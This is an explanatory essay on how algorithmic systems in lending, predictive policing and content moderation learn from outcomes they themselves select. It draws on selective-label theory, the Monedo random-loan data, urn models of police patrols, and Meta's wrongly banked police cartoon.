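Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on approved applicants can produce the worst model that its settings permit, even if lending has no effect on anyone's behavior. In their counterexample, every applicant would repay. A single feature, *x*, equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to a limit *B*. It applies the logistic function to θ*x* to predict the chance of repayment, and the lender approves anyone at 50% or above. The function gives 50% at zero, so with any positive θ the lender approves the 10% and rejects the 90%.

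If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^−θ)

Raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% and worsens them for the 90%, so the best value is 0. Everyone then gets a prediction of 50%, and the lender approves them all. But when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants, the first term disappears. Raising θ then always reduces the loss, and one round of retraining raises θ to *B*.

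With *B* set at 5, the model gives approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected ones 0.7%. Its average loss is 0.007 on the borrowers whose outcomes the lender can see and 4.5 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 for the model with θ = 0. The population never changed, so its sensitivity is zero and it meets the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues. However, their assumption that the developers see all the data does not hold here.

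The example is artificial because a model with one parameter cannot express the fact that everyone repays. A second parameter, a constant added to every score, would solve this if the lender had everyone's outcomes, but it would not reliably help if the lender had only those of approved borrowers. These borrowers all have *x* = 1, so the lender cannot tell from their data how much of a high score comes from the constant and how much from *x*.

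### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo propose a remedy that keeps rejected applicants in the training data without guessing their outcomes. For each one, the lender supplies a range, from *l* to *u*, that must contain the applicant's chance of repaying. If it knows nothing, the range is 0 to 1. The expected loss rises or falls in a straight line as that chance changes, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. Training then minimizes the ordinary loss for approved borrowers plus, for each rejected applicant, a smooth quantity slightly above the worst case:

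loss if the applicant defaults + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ))

Here Δ is the extra loss if the applicant repays instead of defaulting.

This objective gives a θ of about 0.105 in the counterexample with a range of 0 to 1, close to the correct value of 0 and far from 5. But the model still puts the 90% at 47%, just below the cutoff, so the lender still rejects all of them. The method controls the distance between two sets of parameters, and a small distance can leave every decision unchanged.

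For a logistic model, one round of worst-case training ends within (*R*/γ) × *w* of the model that complete data would have produced. *R* is the largest norm of any applicant's feature vector, γ is the strong convexity from the earlier convergence theorem, and *w* is the average width of the ranges, counting approved applicants as zero. If the lender rejects 60% of applicants and their ranges are 0.1 wide, *w* is 0.06. These gaps can accumulate over many rounds. If retraining on complete data would multiply the distance between two models by at most η each round, the eventual distance from the true stable model is at most the largest one-round gap divided by 1 − η. That is twice the gap when η is 0.5 and ten times the gap when η is 0.9. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that worst-case retraining eventually stays within this distance, but not that it settles on one model.

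A lender can narrow the ranges by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If borrowers with a score of 60 repay 80% of the time, and the chance changes by at most one percentage point per point of score, then applicants with a score of 50 must repay between 70% and 90% of the time. For a score of 10, the range is 30% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use. The lender has to assume the maximum rate of change, because data on approved borrowers can't show whether repayment drops sharply just below the cutoff. In a simulation where the true maximum was 0.15, estimates from applicants accepted at random were too high, averaging 0.287 with 2,000 applicants and 0.207 with 10,000.

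They tested the method in a simulated credit market based on FICO scores, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. After each round, scores rose for people likely to repay and fell for the rest, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. A penalty discouraged gaps between the average predicted scores of Black and white applicants. Worst-case training came closest to the model that complete outcomes would have produced, and nearly matched its loss. Training on approved borrowers alone did worse. Pooling three rounds of approved borrowers made almost no difference, since extra rounds add no outcomes for people the lender keeps rejecting.

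By the end, the ranges for rejected applicants averaged about 16% to 24%, so most rejections in this market were justified. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the method would treat a large group of good borrowers the lender had rejected.

### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by assigning outcomes to rejected applicants, a practice called *reject inference*. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters. Other versions use a credit bureau's score or the applicant's record on a different loan. Many rely on the lender's own model. In *hard cutoff augmentation*, for example, the lender labels a rejected applicant good if the model's predicted risk is below a set figure and bad if it is above.

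*Self-learning* repeats this in rounds:

1. Developers train a model on approved borrowers, whose outcomes they know.
2. They use it to score the rejected applicants.
3. They take the applicants with the most extreme scores at either end and label them as the model predicts.
4. They add these applicants to the training data as if they had observed the outcomes.
5. They retrain, score the remaining applicants and repeat until no confident predictions are left.

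*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) explains why this goes wrong. The procedure assumes that labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution, but the lender's scorecard has separated them by their features. The scores in the second step are therefore least reliable for the applicants who differ most from past borrowers. The third step selects confident predictions, which are not necessarily accurate, and after the fourth step a wrong guess counts as much as a real repayment.

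In the earlier example, the self-employed applicants' scores of 60% are the lowest in the pool, so the developers label a batch of them as defaulters, even though they never borrowed anything. The next model trains on dozens of these labels and scores the remaining self-employed applicants even lower, which makes them candidates for the next batch. The lender's data now shows many defaults in a group about which it started with no evidence. Pseudo-labeling in machine learning uses the same procedure and carries the same risk.

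A lender can also make this mistake when it checks its past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, trained a scorecard on approved applicants and applied it to rejected ones. No rejected applicant scored as low-risk, which the study took as a sign that the rejections were based on credit risk. This is some evidence, because the scorecard was trained on actual repayments and could have rated some rejected applicants low-risk. It suggests that the rejected firms resembled approved firms that later defaulted, but it cannot show that the same features predict default among rejected firms. In the counterexample where everyone repays, this test would also have found no low-risk applicants among the 90% whom the lender rejected.

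### What randomly approved loans showed

The best evidence comes from Monedo, a German online lender previously called Kreditech. Several people who worked there co-wrote the two Kozodoi papers. Monedo made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. To obtain an unbiased sample, it approved 1,967 applicants without scoring them. Of these, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers whom Monedo approved in the normal way.

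The scorecard was clearly useful, but the same figures also give a rough estimate of its mistakes. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample came from the same pool as other applicants, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have gone bad, and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid. Monedo's ordinary records did not show those good borrowers. Learning about them was expensive, since about 1,300 of the random loans went bad.

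The 2019 paper compared ways of handling rejected applicants, testing each model both on accepted borrowers and on the random sample. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC, accepted borrowers | AUC, random sample | Good loans in safest 30%, accepted borrowers | Good loans in safest 30%, random sample |
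|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.730 | 0.801 | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Label them all bad | 0.733 | 0.680 | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| Plain self-learning | 0.730 | 0.806 | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Modified self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 | 84.9% | 80.0% |

A lender that ignored rejected applicants and tested its model on accepted borrowers would expect about 16 bad loans in every 100 but get about 21. The same test understated the model's AUC, probably because the random sample included many very weak applications that are easy to rank below good ones. Testing on accepted borrowers can also rank models in the wrong order. Labeling every rejected applicant as bad gave the second-best AUC of the seven methods in the full comparison when tested on accepted borrowers, but the worst on the random sample.

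Kozodoi and colleagues also ranked 28 variants of self-learning by both tests and found almost no correlation between the rankings (−0.0009). A lender that used accepted borrowers to choose among the variants would have done about as well picking at random. The variants differed only in their settings, so many may have performed too similarly for any test to order them well.

Earlier researchers had a few datasets of this kind. In studies from 2003 onward, John Banasik and Jonathan Crook used records from a lender that had approved nearly everyone, including people whom a normal scorecard would reject. With Lyn Thomas, they showed that accuracy measured on accepted borrowers differed from accuracy on a representative sample. They also found little evidence that reject inference improved scorecards, though in Crook and Banasik's tests one form, reweighting, helped more when a lender approved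 fewer applicants.

### Better guesses and better tests

Monedo's data also suggest that reject inference helps only modestly. In the 2024 paper, a model that ignored rejected applicants would have approved loans of which 23.9% went bad, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. Hard cutoff augmentation raised this share slightly, to 24.6%, and plain self-learning left it unchanged. An improved version of self-learning lowered it to 22.1%. The improved version used a simpler model to assign labels, labeled more applicants bad than good, and stopped when performance no longer improved.

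The biggest single gain on the measures that reflect lending costs came from a step before labeling, which discarded the rejected applicants most and least like approved borrowers. The improved method therefore works partly by not guessing whether the most unfamiliar applicants would have repaid. That is sensible for prediction, but the lender still learns nothing about a group it has never lent to.

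Kozodoi and colleagues got better results from changing how the lender tests a model. Their *Bayesian evaluation* adds rejected applicants to the test set and randomly assigns each one an outcome, with the probability of default taken from an earlier scorecard. It repeats the draw many times and averages the model's measured performance. On Monedo's data, tests on accepted borrowers missed the true bad rate by a typical 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for Bayesian evaluation. In a simulation, tests on accepted borrowers predicted a bad rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%.

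The earlier scorecard is also the method's weak point. The researchers corrupted its risk estimates with random errors and general shifts, and Bayesian evaluation still beat testing on accepted borrowers alone. They did not test errors against a particular group, the kind that selective labels preserve. In the counterexample with *B* at 5, the evaluation would draw a repayment outcome for fewer than one in a hundred rejected applicants, even though all of them would have repaid, and the lender would mistakenly conclude that its model was excellent.

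The researchers estimate that using Bayesian evaluation to choose an acceptance rate would raise profit by $29.27 a loan, or about eight percent, against $2.97 for the improved reject inference. Both figures assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, in line with US market statistics, and a loss of half the money owed on each default. The eight percent seems to be a share of the $375 lent rather than of profit. The $29.27 also conflicts with the paper's other estimate, a gain of at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 a loan. The amounts are therefore doubtful, but on either figure the estimated gain from Bayesian evaluation is several times the gain from improving guesses about rejected applicants.

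Monedo's random loans are a single snapshot, so they do not capture what happens when a lender refits its model repeatedly. Kozodoi and colleagues studied that with a simulation of 500 rounds of lending. The model trained on approved borrowers gradually improved as data accumulated, but the bad rate among its approvals stayed about six points higher, on average, than with a model trained on all applicants. Its errors persisted but did not grow. The evidence that selective labels entrench mistakes over many rounds of credit scoring comes from proofs and simulations like this one, while the real loan data support the narrower finding that a lender's own borrowers are a poor test of its model.

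### Errors among the borrowers a lender can see

Observed outcomes do not remove every systematic error either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a large US online platform funded in 2019. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The platform apparently underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women, so women paid too much.

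The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features and the observed repayments. It made the same errors, because US law bars lenders from using race and gender and the permitted features did not fully capture the differences in risk. Adding estimates of race and gender, inferred from names and places of residence, corrected the errors. It would also have raised the approval rate for women by about 1.5 percentage points and lowered the rate for Black applicants by about 3, but these figures are extrapolated from funded loans to people who never received one. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers prices, not approvals, so a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and still pass.

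Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that some fairness measures fail completely when a lender applies them only to approved applicants. *Equality of opportunity*, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. Among approved applicants, that share is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

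Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can create a false gap between groups. Suppose two groups repay equally often, but the lender rejects 60% of applicants in one and 30% in the other, and its model underestimates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 20 percentage points in both. The estimated overall repayment rate is then 12 points too low for the first group and 6 points too low for the second, so the first group appears to have a repayment rate 6 points lower.

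## Policing: records come from where officers are sent

Officers find few offenses in places they do not patrol, so police records have a gap similar to the one in a lender's records, which never show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and commanders send patrols to the areas with the highest forecasts. What those patrols find can then enter the data for the next forecast.

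*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *discovered* incidents, which officers observe in areas where the software sent them, from *reported* incidents, which residents tell the police about, for instance by calling 911. Reported incidents are far more common. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes around 80% of the crimes reported to police to victims and witnesses, and about 6% to officers on the scene. The mix depends on the offense, because a burglary victim has a reason to call the police and the buyer and seller in a drug deal do not.

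Where officers patrol depends on more than crime. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used phone data to map the movements of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighborhood for each percentage point increase in its share of Black residents, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for crime-driven demand for policing.

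### The Oakland simulation

Much of the concern about feedback in policing software comes from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's article *To predict and serve?* (2016). To measure crime without relying on police records, they estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid covering Oakland, California. They did this by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, than in areas outside these clusters.

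Lum and Isaac then ran the police records for every day of 2011 through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This stage involved no feedback, and the algorithm reproduced an imbalance that was already in the records.

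To add feedback, they increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest then kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop is possible but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

PredPol has stated that it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Lum replied to the point about arrests in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, explaining that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The point about drugs remains, and it is more important because police discover most drug crime themselves.

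### Two areas, one officer and an urn

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn model. A precinct has two areas, A and B, and one officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its color decides which area the officer visits.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
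3. If the officer finds one, the urn gains another ball of the same color. If not, it stays as it was.

The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally, it would match A's true share of crime. The model makes the generous assumption that officers find crime at its true rate and without prejudice.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls should then be 50%, but nothing in the process moves it toward that value. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer visits A on 70% of days, and on average 70% of new balls are red too. The share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379, the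 historical counts for two Oakland regions in the paper, the first region's final share will almost certainly be within five points of 62%, even though the true crime rates are equal. The final share therefore depends largely on chance when the historical record is short, and stays close to the starting share when the record is long. The reviewers who approved every score likewise left their model where it started.

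Now suppose that a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B's correct share is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers, B gets 52.4% of the new balls. Once its share reaches 52.4%, it gets 54.8% of the new balls, and when its share is 90% it gets 90.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its current share, so its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the officer ends up going to B every time, even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

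This can take a long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each color needs about 30,000 discovered incidents before B's share reaches two-thirds. It happens faster if the gap in crime rates is wider or if old records expire, as they do in PredPol. One of the paper's simulations used Oakland regions with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days, the simulation converged to a state where the officer went only to the first region, which had 57% of the crime.

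### How residents' reports dampen the effect

Residents' reports come in from both areas wherever the officer goes, so they play the part of Hardt's stable signal. Let *w* be the weight that the data give to reported incidents, leaving 1 − *w* for discovered ones, and let *s* be B's share of visits. If residents report crime at its true rate, the average number of new balls each day is:

- for A, 0.10 × [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]
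- for B, 0.11 × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*s*]

The urn settles when new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in it. Solving for *s* gives these long-run results:

| Weight on residents' reports | B's share of visits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

Even a few reports prevent complete concentration, and with equal weights the error is only about one point. The error grows when crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland regions, equal weights would give the first region 59.9% of visits instead of 56.7%. Some error remains as long as crime rates differ and the data include any discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report at the true rate wherever the police are, and they suspect this makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

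### Correcting the data

Their remedy is for the department to discard some of the discovered incidents, and to discard a larger fraction from areas that officers visit more often. With two areas, it discards each incident with a probability equal to the share of visits that go to the area where the incident was discovered.

If both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer makes 900 of 1,000 visits to A, the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each, which correctly shows that the areas have equal crime rates. This works for any split of visits. Incidents from A enter the data at a rate of A's crime rate × A's share of visits × B's share, and incidents from B at a rate of B's crime rate × B's share × A's share. Dividing one rate by the other cancels the shares and leaves the ratio of the crime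 rates.

Survey statisticians use a similar method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability of collecting it. In this example, it would use all 100 incidents instead of 18. Residents' reports do not need this correction because they do not depend on where the officer goes.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol without altering the algorithm. They simulated a year of policing in pairs of Oakland regions 300 times, retraining PredPol each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and sending officers in proportion to its forecasts. Without the correction, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not converge on the true split between the regions. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the true split. The correction also worked when the data included residents' reports.

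The method corrects only for how often officers visit. If officers in A record minor offenses that officers in B ignore, the corrected data will still contain that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not reflect actual crime. The method also needs some visits to every area, which a few randomly assigned patrols could provide.

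*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), another simulation, supports looking for incidents outside predicted hot spots. Across its 105 configurations of a policing system, the average score for unfair allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulated period. The rate at which police discovered incidents outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in long-term unfairness, and a higher rate made the system fairer.

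### Predictive and hot-spot policing in Baltimore

A police force that rejects predictive software still has to decide where to send its officers. Many forces use *hot-spot policing*, which concentrates patrols where crime has recently been high. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using crime records from Baltimore.

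The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, one of three methods placed 40 or 400 officers around the city. One was PredPol, which gives recent crimes more weight. The other two were hot-spot maps, one based on a month of crime data and the other on at least a year. A lone officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighborhood, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. Residents reported either no crimes or a random 40% of them. The next day's placements used only earlier records and the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported. The researchers ran each method on all crimes and on aggravated assaults alone, with each combination of officer numbers and reporting rates, for eight settings per method.

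Averaged over the whole period, PredPol led to the detection of the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in police presence relative to crime in six. But its lead in accuracy did not last. On the final day, the long-term hot-spot map was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's fairness also deteriorated in more settings overall:

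| Settings, out of eight, in which the measure got worse | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias grew fastest on most measures, but the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could lose its advantage in a longer simulation.

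The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighborhoods. With all crimes, it shifted officers toward White neighborhoods in most settings, and the neighborhoods it most often over-policed were mainly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighborhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. Where a racial gap narrowed, police attention was usually moving from one group toward the other, so the gap might have widened again later.

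The study treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with records that earlier patrols helped to produce. It also assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere and that patrols do not deter crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

A field trial can show what officers actually do, which simulations have to assume. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether the map came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The Markup (2021) describes the study as research by PredPol's founders.

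The racial and ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions stayed level or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% versus 14.9%).

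This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with this algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested in the short term. It does not show that either method was fair, because the comparison would also have found no difference if the analysts and the algorithm had inherited the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were systematically biased.

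We can also learn little about long-run feedback from this design, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions. Incidents that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the next day's map, whether an algorithm or an analyst drew it. Any bias that built up would therefore affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. To measure it, a trial would need to keep each area on one method for much longer than the five to eight months this one ran in each division.

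The algorithm was also less exposed to feedback than the one in the urn model because it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. If it had been trained on arrests, the doubling of arrests inside its boxes would have fed into later forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes.

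A field experiment in Pittsburgh, described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), focused on serious violent crimes because reports of them depend less on whether police are nearby. Its 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, as Akpinar and colleagues note, so arrests from those patrols could hardly have driven a feedback loop.

### When patrols change the crime rate

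In the urn model, patrols affect only how much crime the police find. Real patrols can also prevent crime, which creates feedback in the opposite direction. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied both effects in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes used to produce their daily maps. PredPol kept generating the old maps, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had orders to patrol with similar boxes they did not know about.

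Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase roughly equal to their average level. The evidence for a rise in traffic incidents was weaker. In Hardt's model, feedback strength would be negative for the serious crimes and positive for gunfire calls and traffic incidents. Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of feedback depends on which crimes the software uses.

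Negative feedback can be misleading too. If patrols prevent burglaries, the records will make the area look safe, and the software may send the patrols elsewhere. The gunfire calls, which were among the software's inputs, cast doubt on the assumption that residents' reports do not depend on patrols. Jabri suggests that people may call more readily when police are nearby, or officers may hear the shots themselves.

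Unlike the Los Angeles trial, this study found racial differences. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, with no comparable fall for Black people. The two results are compatible because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared places where officers had orders to patrol with places where they did not.

### Residents' reports are not ground truth

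Using only residents' reports would remove incidents discovered by officers from the feedback loop, but the data could still be wrong. Akpinar and colleagues showed this by simulating Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

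The researchers simulated six years of crime to match each district's population and victimization rate, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometer squares. Usaquén had the city's highest victimization rate, 18%, but its lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model gave it 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, received 126% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

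Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the error came entirely from differences in reporting. These differences can persist through retraining, as the reviewers' lasting bias does, because each new batch of reports contains them too.

Surveys only partly solve the problem. When the researchers divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, the number of hot spots in each district was about right, but the model often chose the wrong squares. The adjustment raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot identify the squares with the most missing reports. Identifying those squares would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas, and the US crime victimization survey does not even publish figures for individual cities.

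A police force also cannot safely guess the direction of the error. US research cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims reported 44% of assaults between Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations, so it would be wrong to assume that reporting is always lowest in Black neighborhoods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to flag regions whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar regions. The method could help identify where to investigate, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

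### Systems in use

By 2015, almost 60 US cities used PredPol, according to Jabri. Outsiders have had little chance to check such systems for feedback. The Markup pointed out that Lum and Isaac's study used no actual PredPol predictions. In Mesa, Arizona, records shaped by discriminatory policing of Latino residents may have influenced a PredPol system, but Akpinar and colleagues report that a lack of transparency about the data made this hard to establish. None of the studies described here followed a deployed system through years of retraining and compared its forecasts with an independent measure of crime.

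Police forces are still adopting tools of this kind. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists hot-spot prediction and resource allocation among the ways UK forces are piloting or already using AI. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, November 2026) reports on a system that directs patrols in Dubai.

Other systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt summarized an investigation by 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Searches after these stops record only discovered incidents, because nobody learns what was in the cars that weren't stopped. If the units use the results to choose which drivers to stop next, they will have no reports from residents to weaken the feedback loop.

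## Content moderation: stored rulings applied to new posts

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. After a platform removes a post, no later event shows whether the removal was right. Lenders, by contrast, eventually learn whether the people they approved have repaid, and police forces at least receive reports from residents. Platforms judge removals against a written policy, which in practice means the policy as reviewers interpret it.

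A quarterly update from Meta (2023), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a typical difficulty. Meta banned praise of dangerous organizations but allowed news reporting about them. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, had asked how reviewers should tell a positive statement in a report on the Taliban from banned praise. The ground truth in such a case is the ruling that a correct reading of the policy would give, and it changes whenever Meta rewrites the policy. A platform can check a reviewer's reading only against another one, from a second reviewer, an appeals reviewer or the Board. If they all misread the policy in the same way, the check will show no error.

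### The police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that reviewers have already ruled on.

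Software converts each image in the bank into a string of data called a hash and looks for matches on the platform. Meta can set a bank to delete the matches, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, commented that such a bank seems to find copies of known images rather than new kinds of violation. So when the software removed the user's post, it had only matched the image to one in the bank.

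A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organizations. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree on each entry, so a second reviewer presumably made the same mistake. The software then removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals and reviewers granted 210 of the appeals, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Every copy the software removed matched a stored ruling, so checking the removals against the bank would have shown no mistakes, even though all of them were wrong.

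The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost on appeal. A reviewer upheld the removal, but under the violence and incitement policy instead of the dangerous organizations policy. Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke neither policy. A log that recorded only "remove" or "keep" would show two matching decisions, although they relied on different rules and both were wrong.

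Each successful appeal restored one post but left the hash in the bank, so later copies were still removed. Meta had a system that was supposed to link successful appeals to the bank entry. Around the time Meta removed the user's post, the system alerted an engineering team to the removals and successful appeals. A month later, Meta had still not reviewed the entry, and the Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted the people responsible for the review.

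Meta did not reverse the remaining removals, including those of users who had not appealed, until the Board selected the case. Meta verified the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If one in ten affected users appealed, there were about 2,150 removals, and about 1,940 copies were still down after the successful appeals.

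### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry after frequent successful appeals, limit how long corrections take, and publish error rates for its banks. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams were using and more would adopt. It pauses enforcement on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that staff can review the entry. Such a rule would probably have paused enforcement on the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal. Staff also move cleared images to "ignore" banks, which prevent further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks because later steps in the process may correct earlier errors.

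In May 2023, Meta reported that in some policy areas it now required at least three reviewers to agree before adding an image to a bank. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they are, and each reviewer is wrong on 5% of images, two will both be wrong on one image in 400, and three on one in 8,000. But if the reviewers all mistake a satirical crest for a gang emblem, a third reviewer makes no difference. In the same update, Meta acknowledged a delay between a successful appeal and the removal of the image from the bank, which it hoped to shorten through automation.

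By November, Meta (2023) considered the recommendation on appeals complete, although a working group was still revising the rules for reassessing entries. Meta had not set a maximum time for corrections and did not expect to report on that again until the third quarter of 2024.

### Past rulings as precedents

A matching bank applies a ruling to copies of the same image. Some newer systems apply past rulings to posts that merely resemble earlier ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe one called CaseLaw, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They tested it mainly on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators sort into four levels from safe to high risk. It works as follows:

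1. Twenty senior moderators label a first set of cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels go through double-blind review. The batch passes if agreement exceeds 95%; otherwise, moderators revise the labels and review them again.
2. Once the system is running, it logs new cases in a separate store. From time to time, moderators audit a sample. A batch can enter the library of precedents if the recorded labels match the auditors' judgments at least 95% of the time.
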